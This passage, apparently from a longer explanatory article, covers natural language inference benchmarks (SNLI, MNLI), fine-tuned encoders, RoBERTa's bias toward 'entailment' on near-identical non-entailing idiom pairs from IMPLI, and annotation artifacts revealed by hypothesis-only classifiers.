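# Why fine-tuned natural language inference models fail on near-identical non-entailing pairs, and how spurious correlations inflate their benchmark scores

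## The inference task, its benchmarks and fine-tuned models

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A program labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" if the premise doesn't settle whether it is true. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may or may not be puppies chasing a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because a dog cannot run and sit at the same time. All four sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) gave to the people who wrote the dataset presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning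 natural language inference*.

The task became a standard test of language understanding, although it looks narrow. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) gave the usual reason, which is that doing well at NLI requires a thorough representation of what sentences mean, including their quantifiers, tenses, pronouns and ambiguities, but no other difficult skill. On that view, a high score is evidence of comprehension. Their dataset, MNLI, was for years among the most popular benchmarks for language models, but Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) noted in *Lost in Inference* that developers of large language models had almost entirely stopped reporting it.

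"Follows from" has a looser meaning in NLI than in logic. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes formal entailment, which must hold however the non-logical words are reinterpreted, from semantic entailment, which keeps the meanings of those words fixed. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only in the semantic sense, because the inference depends on what "thin" and "overweight" mean. NLI relaxes the standard further. The organisers of the first shared challenge on the task, held in 2005 when it was called "recognizing textual entailment", counted a pair as entailment if a person who read the first text would typically infer that the second is most likely true. In guidelines reproduced in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020), they told annotators to accept inferences that are very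 probable but not certain, and to assume common knowledge, such as that a country's president is also a citizen of it. The dogs in the example could be running through an indoor sports field, but the pair still counts as entailment because no ordinary reader would suppose so.

The correct label of a pair is whatever label people give it, so how people write and label the pairs matters a good deal.

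### How crowd workers wrote SNLI and MNLI

Bowman's group at Stanford built the first large NLI dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), from photo captions. About 2,500 workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk saw captions without the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and the new ones became the entailed, neutral and contradicting hypotheses.

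Workers never saw the photo, but telling them that both sentences described it mostly removed ambiguity about whether the sentences referred to the same event. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe one event, and are neutral if they describe two. The method yielded 550,152 training pairs, with 10,000 more for development (tuning and checking models) and 10,000 for the final test.

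Captions, though, describe visible scenes and seldom mention beliefs, possibilities or the order of events. Williams and colleagues wanted harder material and collected MNLI, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus, in much the same way from ten genres of English, among them fiction, travel guides, government reports and telephone conversations. For each premise, a worker from a group of 387 wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, plus 20,000 for development and 20,000 for testing. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data. Test pairs from those five form the "matched" set, and pairs from the other five form the "mismatched" set, which shows whether a model works on unfamiliar kinds of text.

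Every worker wrote one hypothesis per label, so the labels are almost perfectly balanced. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) gives their shares in the MNLI training data as 33.3%, 33.3% and 33.4%. In the matched development set, they range from 31.8% to 35.5%.

Four other workers labelled each development and test pair without knowing which label the writer intended, and the majority among the five votes, including the writer's, became the official, or "gold", label. All five agreed on 58.2% of the MNLI pairs. Some of the disagreements are understandable, such as when one of the four checkers thought "I am a lacto-vegetarian" entails "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" and the other three chose neutral. Nobody checked the training pairs this way, so they carry the label the writer intended. The majority agreed with the writer on 92.6% of the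 checked pairs, so a small share of the training labels is probably wrong or debatable.

The procedure is cheap and produces large, balanced datasets. However, the same workers, following the same instructions, wrote both the training and test hypotheses, so any writing habits they had, such as how they tended to negate a sentence, can appear in both sets.

### What fine-tuning involves

Most models discussed in connection with the idiom failure are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a neural network that turns each word or piece of a word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. The best-known is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained in two stages.

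The first stage, pretraining, needs no labels. The training program picks 15% of the word pieces in a text at random, hides most of them, and adjusts the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. BERT was trained this way on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, and was also trained to predict whether one passage directly followed another in the source. RoBERTa (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) keeps the same basic design but was trained without the consecutive-passage task, for longer, in larger batches, and on about ten times as much text.

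Fine-tuning is the second stage, and it is where the NLI pairs come in. For one pair it goes as follows.

1. The program joins the premise and the hypothesis into a single sequence, with a special marker at the very start and another between the two sentences.
2. The encoder processes the whole sequence at once, so that every word of the hypothesis can influence the vector of every word of the premise, and the reverse. The vector of the opening marker, call it *C*, serves as a summary of the pair. In the smaller version of BERT it has 768 numbers.
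3. A new output layer, a table of weights *W* with one row per label, turns *C* into three scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: *p* = softmax(*CW*ᵀ).
4. The program computes the loss, −log *p*(correct label). With natural logarithms, a model that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 incurs a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs a loss of about 2.3.
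5. An optimiser then shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. It changes all the weights, those of the pretrained encoder included.

Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT in batches of 32 pairs, going through the training data three times, or roughly 37,000 updates for MNLI. Only the output layer's weights are new. The smaller BERT has 3 × 768 = 2,304 of them, compared with about 110 million that pretraining has already set. This is why fine-tuning is quick (at most an hour on the specialised hardware they used) and why people expected it to carry over whatever the encoder had learned about language.

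Step 4 does not depend on how the model arrives at the label. If a superficial pattern predicts the label for most of the training pairs, using it lowers the loss, and the few pairs that break the pattern only weakly counteract this. The study of NLI models in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) starts from this observation.

To measure accuracy, researchers run the model on pairs it did not see in training, take the label with the highest probability, and count how often it matches the gold label. Always choosing the most common label gives 36.5% accuracy on the matched MNLI test set and 35.6% on the mismatched one. When Williams and colleagues introduced MNLI, their best model, which had no pretrained encoder, reached about 72% on both. The larger BERT scored 86.7% on the matched test set and 85.9% on the mismatched one, and RoBERTa scored 90.2% on both halves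 of the development set. On SNLI, the four small encoders in *Atomic-SNLI* (2026) score between 91.4% and 92.4%.

These scores are high, considering that a single annotator's label matches the gold label in 88.7% of cases on MNLI. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI errors made by Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model that they prompted with examples rather than fine-tuned, and found room for interpretation in every one. From the benchmark alone, one could reasonably conclude that the task is close to solved.

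The held-out test pairs are new, but they come from the same source as the training pairs. Even the mismatched set changes only the genre of the premises, and its hypotheses are produced in the same way. Held-out accuracy therefore measures how well a model handles more pairs of the same kind, and relying on a pattern specific to those pairs will raise the score just as real inference does.

### Two labels instead of three

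Researchers who test inference outside the benchmark often write their own pairs, and many merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, "non-entailment", because the line between the two is the least clear in the scheme. On SNLI, agreement between annotators (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give) was 0.77 for contradiction and 0.72 for entailment but only 0.60 for neutral. McCoy and colleagues ran into this problem with pairs such as "The actor was helped by the judge" and "The actor helped the judge". Strictly, the pair is neutral, because the actor might have helped the judge as well. But a reader may take the premise to suggest that the actor did not, which points to contradiction. On either reading the premise does not entail the hypothesis, so the merged label is correct, and it is enough for many purposes.

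An alternative to merging labels is to use a dataset with no neutral pairs, as *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo, 2026) does in part of its testing. Merging is older, since the 2005 challenge already had only two answers. The benchmark suite *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) also merges labels for several later challenges.

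A model that chooses among three labels needs a rule for converting its output to two. McCoy's group took the most probable label and counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment". Another rule is to add the probabilities of neutral and contradiction before comparing them with entailment. If a model assigns 0.40 to entailment, 0.35 to neutral and 0.25 to contradiction, the first rule gives "entailment" and the second "non-entailment". In practice the choice made little difference, because the models nearly always put more than half of the probability on one label. Merging neutral and contradiction before training also gave similar results. Stowe, Utama and Gurevych (2022) did this when they trained RoBERTa on MNLI for *IMPLI*, whose dataset of idioms and metaphors is the source of the puzzle below.

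Merging changes what counts as a good score. Random guessing gets a third of the pairs right with three balanced labels and half right with two labels, whatever their proportions. With two labels, a model that always gives the same answer can score much higher or lower than half. About a third of MNLI is entailment, so after merging, a model that always answers "non-entailment" scores about 67%. Challenge sets, which researchers build so that a suspected shortcut gives wrong answers on some of the pairs, often contain equal numbers of both labels, as does HANS, the challenge set from McCoy's group.

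| Test pairs | Random guessing | Always "entailment" | Always "non-entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, labels merged | 50% | about 33% | about 67% |
| HANS, all pairs | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| HANS, non-entailing pairs only | 50% | 0% | 100% |

A model could score 50% overall on a balanced set by guessing or by labelling every pair "entailment". Only separate scores for the two labels can distinguish these cases, and a score far below 50% on the non-entailing pairs indicates a systematic bias towards "entailment". Class frequencies in MNLI cannot explain this bias, because two thirds of the training pairs are non-entailing and a model that merely followed the frequencies would favour non-entailment.

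### Idioms, metaphors and their paraphrases

In figurative language, the speaker means something other than the literal meaning of the words. An idiom is a set phrase whose meaning a reader cannot work out from its separate words, such as "kick the bucket", which means to die. A metaphor describes one kind of thing in terms that belong to another, as in "My computer battery died", which applies a word for living things to a device. A literal paraphrase restates the sentence in plain words. Stowe and colleagues paraphrase the battery example as "My computer battery lost all power."

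Turning this into an NLI pair is simple. The figurative sentence is the premise and its literal paraphrase is the hypothesis. "Jamie was pissed off this afternoon" entails "Jamie was irritated this afternoon", and anyone who knows the idiom will agree. To get a non-entailing pair, one keeps the premise and alters the paraphrase so that it misses the meaning:

- "I've been knocked out cold" entails "I've been knocked unconscious".
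- "I've been knocked out cold" does not entail "I've been knocked out into the cold air".

The non-entailed hypothesis repeats every word of the premise, so if anything it looks more like the premise than the entailed one does. Metaphors can also produce such pairs. For example, "You must adhere to the rules" does not entail "You must adhere the rules to the wall".

Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, separate explicit entailments, which follow from word meanings and grammar, from implied ones, which need a further step such as applying world knowledge or interpreting a figure of speech. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart, and it labelled only 3.68% of the entailments in MNLI as implied. A model that they fine-tuned on MNLI recognised 96.5% of the explicit entailments in their test data but only 52.8% of the implied ones. Fine-tuned models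 might therefore also fail to recognise the correct paraphrases of idioms, but the result may not carry over, because the implied examples mostly involve conversation and social norms, and replacing an idiom with its dictionary meaning is arguably closer to swapping synonyms.

For idioms, models fine-tuned on MNLI label most correct paraphrases as entailed. However, they often also predict "entailment" when a few changed words make the hypothesis wrong.

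## The experiment on idioms and metaphors

Stowe and colleagues found this pattern with IMPLI (Idiomatic and Metaphoric Paired Language Inference), a dataset of 25,860 English sentence pairs. Of these, 24,029 are "silver" pairs, which a program made by swapping a phrase in an existing sentence for one that an annotator had written or corrected. The other 1,831 are "gold" pairs, which people wrote by hand. This use of "gold" is unrelated to the majority labels of MNLI. Two graduate students in linguistics did the writing and correcting, to avoid the known problems of crowdsourcing.

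### Building the pairs

The silver idiom pairs rest on the assumption that an idiom has a literal paraphrase that can replace it in any context. The procedure had four steps.

1. The researchers collected sentences with idioms from three existing corpora, in which people had already marked each idiom as figurative or literal.
2. They looked up the idioms in free online dictionaries. The annotators then corrected each definition until it was accurate and could take the idiom's place in a sentence. This gave 697 definitions.
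3. A program put the definition in place of the idiom and conjugated its verb to match.
4. With the help of a parser (software that analyses grammar), the program discarded replacements that did not fit the sentence.

If the original writer used the idiom figuratively, the new sentence should follow from the old one. "He's stuck in bed, which is his hard cheese" entails "He's stuck in bed, which is his bad luck", because "hard cheese" is a British idiom for bad luck. There are 16,652 pairs of this kind.

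If the writer meant the words literally, the same replacement produces something false or absurd, and the pair is non-entailing. A sentence about Swiss cheeses, "sometimes referred to as hard cheeses", does not entail that people sometimes refer to them as bad luck. There are only 886 of these pairs, or one for every 19 figurative ones. Literal uses are more common in the largest source, the MAGPIE corpus, where figurative uses outnumber them by only 2.5 to 1, as *Potential Idiomatic Expression (PIE)-English* (Adewumi, Vadoodi and colleagues, 2021) reports. The PIE-English corpus, which IMPLI also draws on, has a smaller share of literal uses, 1,140 out of 20,174. The grammar check in step 4 probably removed many literal uses. For example, replacing "out of this world" with its idiomatic meaning, "wonderful", in a sentence about things that literally "point out of this world" gives the ungrammatical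 "These point wonderful".

To get more non-entailing pairs, Stowe's group asked the annotators for adversarial definitions, which are wrong meanings that would seem reasonable to somebody who had never heard the idiom. For "man of the cloth" (a clergyman) the annotators wrote "tailor", and for "come clean" (confess) they wrote "bathe". The program then replaced the idioms in figurative sentences with these definitions. For example, "He was as right as rain" does not entail "He was as reliable as rain", because the idiom means he was perfectly well. This method yielded 6,116 pairs.

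For metaphors, the annotators started from short phrases and replaced the metaphorical word, so that "drop prices" became "reduce prices". The program then made the same replacements in sentences from the web. For example, "They ran through the airport to catch their flight" entails "They ran through the airport to board their flight". All the silver metaphor pairs are entailing. Stowe and colleagues say they made 745 of them, but their dataset summary lists 375, and only 375 fits the total of 24,029.

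The gold pairs begin with a figurative sentence that an annotator rewrote literally. "Avon treads warily" became "Avon proceeds warily", for example. The annotator then wrote a second hypothesis that does not follow, while keeping as much of the original wording as possible. For idioms, the instruction was to add or adjust words so as to force a literal reading:

- "The old girl finally kicked the bucket" does not entail "The girl kicked the bucket on the right".
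- "Now Paul will think twice" does not entail "Now Paul will score twice".
- For a metaphor, "The gun kicked into my shoulder" does not entail "The mule kicked into my shoulder".

For the last group of gold pairs, the annotators took the correct definition of an idiom and replaced a key word with its antonym. For example, "Alison makes the grade for Scotland" does not entail "Alison fails for Scotland", and "I'll catch a cold" does not entail "I'll become healthy".

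These non-entailing pairs test different abilities. Rejecting "reliable as rain" requires knowledge of what the idiom means, or at least of what it does not mean. In the Swiss cheese pair, knowledge of the idiom can hurt, because a model that has memorised "hard cheese means bad luck" and ignores the context will accept the replacement. Recognising that a gun is not a mule requires no knowledge of metaphor.

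### Accuracy on each kind of pair

Stowe's group tested their fine-tuned RoBERTa on IMPLI without training it on any of these pairs. They repeated the fine-tuning and testing five times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples, and averaged the results. The larger RoBERTa scored 89.9% on both the matched and mismatched MNLI sets. The table below gives its accuracy on IMPLI. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, shows how often the model chose "entailment".

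| Pairs | Number | Correct label | Accuracy | Labelled "entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms, silver: definition, figurative context | 16,652 | entailment | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Idioms, silver: definition, literal context | 886 | non-entailment | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| Idioms, silver: adversarial definition | 6,116 | non-entailment | 41.8% | 58.2% |
| Idioms, gold: hand-written paraphrase | 532 | entailment | 88.9% | 88.9% |
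| Idioms, gold: antonym | 375 | non-entailment | 77.7% | 22.3% |
| Idioms, gold: hand-written non-entailment | 254 | non-entailment | 34.8% | 65.2% |
| Metaphors, silver: literal replacement | 375 | entailment | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Metaphors, gold: hand-written paraphrase | 388 | entailment | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Metaphors, gold: hand-written non-entailment | 282 | non-entailment | 84.0% | 16.0% |

On the entailing pairs, the model does about as well as on MNLI. On two kinds of non-entailing idiom pairs, it does worse than a coin toss, scoring 41.8% on the adversarial definitions and 34.8% on the hand-written hypotheses. Something in these pairs must be biasing it towards "entailment".

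The smaller RoBERTa has the same weakness. It scored 40.9% on the adversarial definitions and 31.1% on the hand-written non-entailing idioms, and the larger model scored only a few points higher. *IEKG* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern on the gold idioms for a different pretrained model, BART, which labelled 96% of the entailing pairs correctly, 81% of the antonym pairs and 35% of the hand-written non-entailing ones. This was not an exact replication, because BART's training data included silver pairs from IMPLI as well as MNLI.

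Stowe's group examined the errors on non-entailing pairs and found that they cluster where the two sentences are nearly identical. The group also found that how much an idiom tends to change its form matters little, and that adding idiom pairs to the training data brings only small gains.

A single score would hide all of this. Based on the accuracies in the table, the model correctly labels about 14,420 of the entailing pairs, 475 of the literal-context pairs and 2,560 of the adversarial pairs. That is about 17,450 correct answers across the 23,654 silver idiom pairs, or 74%. But 70% of the pairs are entailing, so a program that ignored both sentences and always answered "entailment" would score only four points less.

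One remedy is to average the accuracies on the two labels, so that both count equally even if one has more pairs. The model gets 86.6% of the entailing silver pairs right and about 43% of all the non-entailing pairs, for an average of 65%. Giving the same answer for every pair gets 50%. By this measure, the model has some ability to tell the two labels apart, but not much.

On the gold idiom pairs, the model scores 73% overall, almost the same as on the silver pairs. But always answering "entailment" would score only 46% on the gold pairs, because more than half of them are non-entailing.

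### Bias and discrimination

A model can fail on non-entailing pairs in two ways. It may be able to tell good paraphrases from bad ones but label too many pairs "entailment", or it may not be able to tell them apart. A stricter threshold for "entailment" would fix the first problem, but in the second case it would only replace wrongly accepted paraphrases with wrongly rejected ones.

Psychologists' standard way to separate the two is signal detection theory, which they developed for tasks in which a person must decide whether a faint stimulus is present. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, the theory assumes that each trial produces some amount of evidence, which varies randomly, and that the person answers "yes" when it exceeds a criterion. In NLI, the evidence is the model's internal score for "entailment". Entailing pairs should tend to have higher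 scores than non-entailing pairs, and the model answers "entailment" whenever the score exceeds a fixed threshold.

The calculation needs two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of entailing pairs that the model labels "entailment", and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of non-entailing pairs that it also labels "entailment". The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell) curve, measured in standard deviations, so that *z*(0.50) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. The two measures, with formulas as given in *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, are

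- discrimination: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- bias: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A *d′* of zero means the model cannot distinguish the two kinds of pair. A negative *c* means it leans towards "entailment", and a positive *c* means it leans towards "non-entailment".

For the hand-written gold idioms, *H* is 0.889 and *F* is 0.652. Then *z*(*H*) = 1.22 and *z*(*F*) = 0.39, so *d′* is about 0.8 and *c* about −0.8. For the gold metaphors, *H* is 0.871 and *F* is 0.160, which gives a *d′* of about 2.1 and a *c* of about −0.1. Stowe and colleagues did not report these values. They are calculations from the accuracies they published, as are the others here:

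| Entailing pairs | Non-entailing pairs | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver idioms | Literal context | 87% | 46% | 1.2 | −0.5 |
| Silver idioms | Adversarial definition | 87% | 58% | 0.9 | −0.7 |
| Gold idioms | Hand-written | 89% | 65% | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Gold idioms | Antonym | 89% | 22% | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| Gold metaphors | Hand-written | 87% | 16% | 2.1 | −0.1 |

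On the hand-written idioms, the model leans heavily towards "entailment" and is also bad at telling the pairs apart. But *d′* is clearly above zero, so it is not just answering "entailment" to everything that looks like an idiom.

If the assumptions of the theory hold, correcting the bias with a stricter threshold would close only about four points of the 24-point difference in average accuracy between idioms and metaphors. The best possible average accuracy over the two labels then depends only on *d′*. It is 66% for the idioms, where the model achieves 62%, and about 86% for the metaphors, where the model is already at its optimum. Raising the threshold until the model wrongly accepted only 16% of the non-entailing idiom pairs, the same rate as for metaphors, would also reduce the share of correct idiom paraphrases it recognises from 89% to about 43%.

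The model applies the same weights and threshold to idiom and metaphor pairs, and its hit rates for the two are nearly equal. However, most of the hand-written non-entailing idiom pairs score above the threshold, while most of the non-entailing metaphor pairs score below it. This produces both the low *d′* and the strongly negative *c* for idioms. Calling *c* "bias" could therefore mislead, because the model does not become more lenient when a pair contains an idiom.

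The usual form of the theory also assumes that the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width. Testing this would require the model's probabilities for the individual pairs, not just one hit rate and one false-alarm rate. The estimates of how a new threshold would perform depend on this assumption, so they are rough. Chance variation in which pairs the annotators wrote is less of a concern, because it amounts to about 0.2 either way for the two hand-written sets, and the difference between them is 1.3.

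The larger problem is that nobody matched the idioms and metaphors item by item for length, familiarity or amount of changed wording. The two sets come from different source texts, and the annotators altered them in different ways. In many non-entailing metaphor pairs, they kept the metaphor and changed something beside it, as with the gun and the mule, or turned "On their tracks his eyes were fastened" into a sentence about his hands. Chakrabarty, Saakyan and colleagues (2022) made a related complaint in *FLUTE* about "He absorbed the knowledge or beliefs of his tribe", which IMPLI pairs with the non-entailed hypothesis "He absorbed the beverages of his tribe". The hypothesis uses the verb literally instead of contradicting the metaphor, so a model can reject it from the difference between "beverages" and "beliefs".

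The metaphor test may be easier to pass without understanding, so the two values of *d′* do not show that RoBERTa understands metaphors but not idioms. However, some of the idiom pairs also contain easy edits, differing by a single unrelated word ("think twice" and "score twice"). The published accuracies do not show how often the model gets those pairs right.

### Why antonym pairs are easier

Comparing pairs within the idioms avoids some of these problems. The gold antonym pairs and the hand-written non-entailing pairs both concern idioms, and both can be compared with the same 532 entailing pairs. *d′* is 2.0 with the antonyms but 0.8 with the hand-written hypotheses. With antonyms, the model does about as well on idioms as on metaphors. How the non-entailing hypotheses were made evidently matters more than whether the premise contains an idiom.

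Antonyms had already proved easy in an earlier test of figurative language. Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, assembled more than 12,500 pairs with similes, metaphors and irony. A simile is an explicit comparison, usually with "like". Their simile pairs work as follows:

- "An ordinary citizen coming to power in this way is like a green moon" entails "An ordinary citizen coming to power in this way is unprecedented".
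- The same premise does not entail the hypothesis that ends in "common".

For the metaphors, an expert had replaced the verb of a literal sentence with a metaphorical one. "The tax cut will fertilize the economy" entails "The tax cut will help the economy", and the non-entailed hypothesis replaces "help" with an antonym. The researchers chose the antonyms by hand, because automatic substitution often produced ungrammatical sentences. The final sets contain 600 simile pairs and 613 metaphor pairs, each split almost evenly between entailment and non-entailment.

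The larger RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 85% on the similes and 88% on the metaphors. A much simpler model that averages the vectors of the words in each sentence scored 51% and 55%, barely better than guessing. Chakrabarty and colleagues published only the overall accuracy, but half the pairs are non-entailing, so even if all of RoBERTa's errors fell on those pairs, it would still have got 71% of the non-entailing similes and 76% of the non-entailing metaphors right. Both figures are at least twice its accuracy on the hand-written idiom pairs in IMPLI, and in the same range as the 78% on IMPLI's antonyms.

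In these metaphor pairs, the premise and hypothesis differ only in the verb. So the model does not always predict "entailment" for nearly identical sentences, and changing the right kind of word can be enough to prevent it. But from "The avalanche pulverized anything standing in its way", RoBERTa wrongly inferred that the avalanche protected everything in its way. Chakrabarty's group noticed that errors like this tended to involve less conventional metaphors.

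Antonyms may help for at least two reasons. Stowe's group suggested that the opposition between words acts as a marker of non-entailment. With idioms, however, the premise does not always contain the opposing word. "Fails" is the opposite of "succeeds", which appears in the definition of "makes the grade" but not in the premise. To detect that opposition, the model must encode something about the idiom's meaning. Alternatively, it may have learned to label hypotheses that contain words like "fails" as non-entailed, with little use of the premise. The accuracies are consistent with both explanations. Chakrabarty and colleagues similarly suspected that antonyms alone might be enough for RoBERTa to choose the right label on their irony pairs, in which most of the hypotheses contain an antonym or a negation.

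RoBERTa's scores on irony are high but uninformative, because always answering "non-entailment" would score at least as well. RoBERTa got 93.4% on 2,000 ironic messages paired with their intended meanings, the same as always answering "non-entailment" would get. It got 94.8% on a second set in which every pair is non-entailing, so that answer would get 100%.

### How far label errors could explain the gap

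If many of the pairs labeled non-entailing in IMPLI were really entailing, RoBERTa's score would be too low, because correct predictions on those pairs would be counted as errors.

Stowe's group had two annotators judge 100 silver pairs from each broad category, and an expert settled their disagreements. They found the intended label correct for 88% of the entailing idiom pairs, 90% of the non-entailing idiom pairs and 97% of the entailing metaphor pairs. The same two annotators had written the definitions, so they may have been somewhat generous to their own work.

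The model scored 41.8% on the adversarial definitions. If 10% of these have the wrong label and, most favourably for the model, all of them are among its apparent errors, then it got 41.8 of every 90 validly labelled pairs right, which is 46%. This narrows the 45-point gap between the entailing and adversarial silver pairs by less than five points. A sample of 100 is small, so the true share of wrong labels could plausibly be as high as 17%, but even that would raise the model's accuracy only to about 50%. Wrong labels among the entailing pairs could hide a larger gap, since the model's 86.6% there is already close to the 88% of labels that the annotators judged correct.

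Stowe and colleagues checked the literal-context pairs together with the adversarial ones and reported a single figure for both. The literal-context pairs make up only an eighth of the silver non-entailing pairs, so a random sample of 100 would include about 13 of them, too few to tell whether their labels are reliable.

They may be worse, because their labels depend on whether somebody marked the original sentence as literal or figurative, and in MAGPIE that was a crowd worker. *MAGPIE* (Haagsma, Bos and Nissim, 2020) reports that a wave of workers passed the test questions but then chose labels at random, until the researchers stopped using the open pool. On a minority of hard cases, agreement was usually below 50%, and the researchers collected up to nine judgements for these. When a figurative use is mislabelled "literal", IMPLI turns a correct paraphrase into a "non-entailing" pair.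 The grammar check would not catch the error, since the definition fits the sentence.

Because figurative uses are so much more common, even a low rate of such mistakes could distort the result. If the number of figurative uses that workers mislabeled "literal" equaled just 1% of the figurative pairs in IMPLI, about 170 of the 886 pairs would be invalid, or nearly a fifth. The model's accuracy on the valid pairs could then be as high as 66% instead of 53.6%. This is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the real error rate, but the 53.6% deserves less trust than the other figures.

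Some pairs are odd even if their labels are defensible. "Pour in the soup" and "Pour in trouble" form a non-entailing pair, made from the idiom "in the soup". The premise is an instruction and the hypothesis hardly means anything. "How have you weathered the storm?" is labelled as entailing "How have you succeeded in getting through the difficult situation?", but a question is neither true nor false, so strictly speaking it entails nothing. A reader can only judge whether the two questions ask the same thing. Stowe's group ran a parser over the silver pairs, which analysed between 82% and 90% of the sentences as ordinary complete sentences, compared with 91% to 98% for MNLI. Unusual sentences are therefore somewhat more common in IMPLI than in the training data, and they may account for a few errors. But they also occur in the entailing pairs, which the model classifies well.

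Nobody measured how well people do on IMPLI, and 100% may not be attainable. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026), native speakers averaged 94% on multiple-choice questions about idioms, ranging from 88% to 100% across languages. That was a different task, so it gives only a rough idea of how people would do on IMPLI. Even if they scored only around 90% on its non-entailing pairs, the model would still be far behind.

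Stowe and colleagues reported no check of the labels for the gold pairs, which produce the largest gap. The model scored 88.9% on the entailing idioms and 34.8% on the hand-written non-entailing ones, a difference of 54 points. If 10% of the non-entailing labels were wrong, the second score could rise to 39%. At least three in five would have to be wrong to explain the whole difference. Experts wrote these hypotheses specifically so that they would not follow, and two later results also make that many errors very unlikely. Zeng and colleagues used a version of BART with extra training on the meanings of idioms, which got 68% of the same non-entailing idiom pairs right and still recognised 96% of the entailing ones. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025) found that a prompted model agreed with 95% of the labels on the gold metaphors.

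## Labels that can be guessed from the hypothesis alone

During fine-tuning, a model can lower its loss by using any pattern that predicts the label, so the bias towards "entailment" on idioms may come from patterns in the NLI training pairs. A simple way to look for such patterns is to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone. A hypothesis such as "There are animals outdoors" has no correct label by itself, because the label describes its relation to a premise. A hypothesis-only model should therefore do no better than always guessing the most common label, unless the wording of the hypotheses helps predict the label.

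In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested whether labels could be predicted from the hypothesis alone. They used fastText, a classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. It chose the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test hypotheses, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched half and 52.3% on the mismatched half, compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the most common label. Two other simple classifiers produced similar results.

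Some of the correct answers on SNLI are luck, so fewer than two thirds of its labels can be identified from the hypothesis alone. A program that could identify the label for half of the SNLI pairs, and gave the most common label for the rest, would also score 67%. The same calculation gives 29% of the pairs for the matched half of MNLI, which is much lower than for SNLI but still large.

### How writing habits leave cues

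An annotation artifact is a regularity in a dataset that reveals the label and comes from how people wrote or collected the examples. Gururangan's group traced the artifacts in SNLI and MNLI to the writing task. A worker who has to produce a true, a possible and a false sentence for one caption after another will look for recipes that work with almost any caption. For the SNLI premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the hypotheses were:

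- Entailment: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The worker made the description more general. In the same way, a dog becomes an animal, a guitar an instrument and a beach "outdoors".
- Neutral: "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." The worker added a purpose that the caption does not mention. Adding a cause or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad" works too.
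- Contradiction: "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The worker added a negation. Another quick method is to say that somebody is sleeping, which rules out almost any activity in a photo.

These recipes also affect the length of hypotheses. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Length is a weaker cue in MNLI.

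Each example is still correct on its own. A dog is an animal, and the premise about the woman with the sticks does contradict the hypothesis that she is not taking money. The artifact exists only in the dataset as a whole, where certain wordings occur far more often with one label than with the others.

Workers may have picked up some of these habits by imitating an example in the instructions, as Gururangan and colleagues suspected. The example, about two dogs, mentions "animals outdoors", running "to catch a stick" and "sitting on a couch". Proebsting and Poliak (2025) provide some further evidence in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*. In their sample of SNLI, 81% of the hypotheses containing "couch" are contradictions. They also gave the SNLI instructions to three language models, which copied the example more heavily than the workers had. When Mistral 7B used "There", as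 in "There are animals outdoors", the hypothesis was an entailment 99% of the time.

### Pointwise mutual information

To find the words that give labels away, Gururangan's group calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ]

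*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that Church and Hanks used the measure in 1990 to find associated words, such as "drink" and "coffee".

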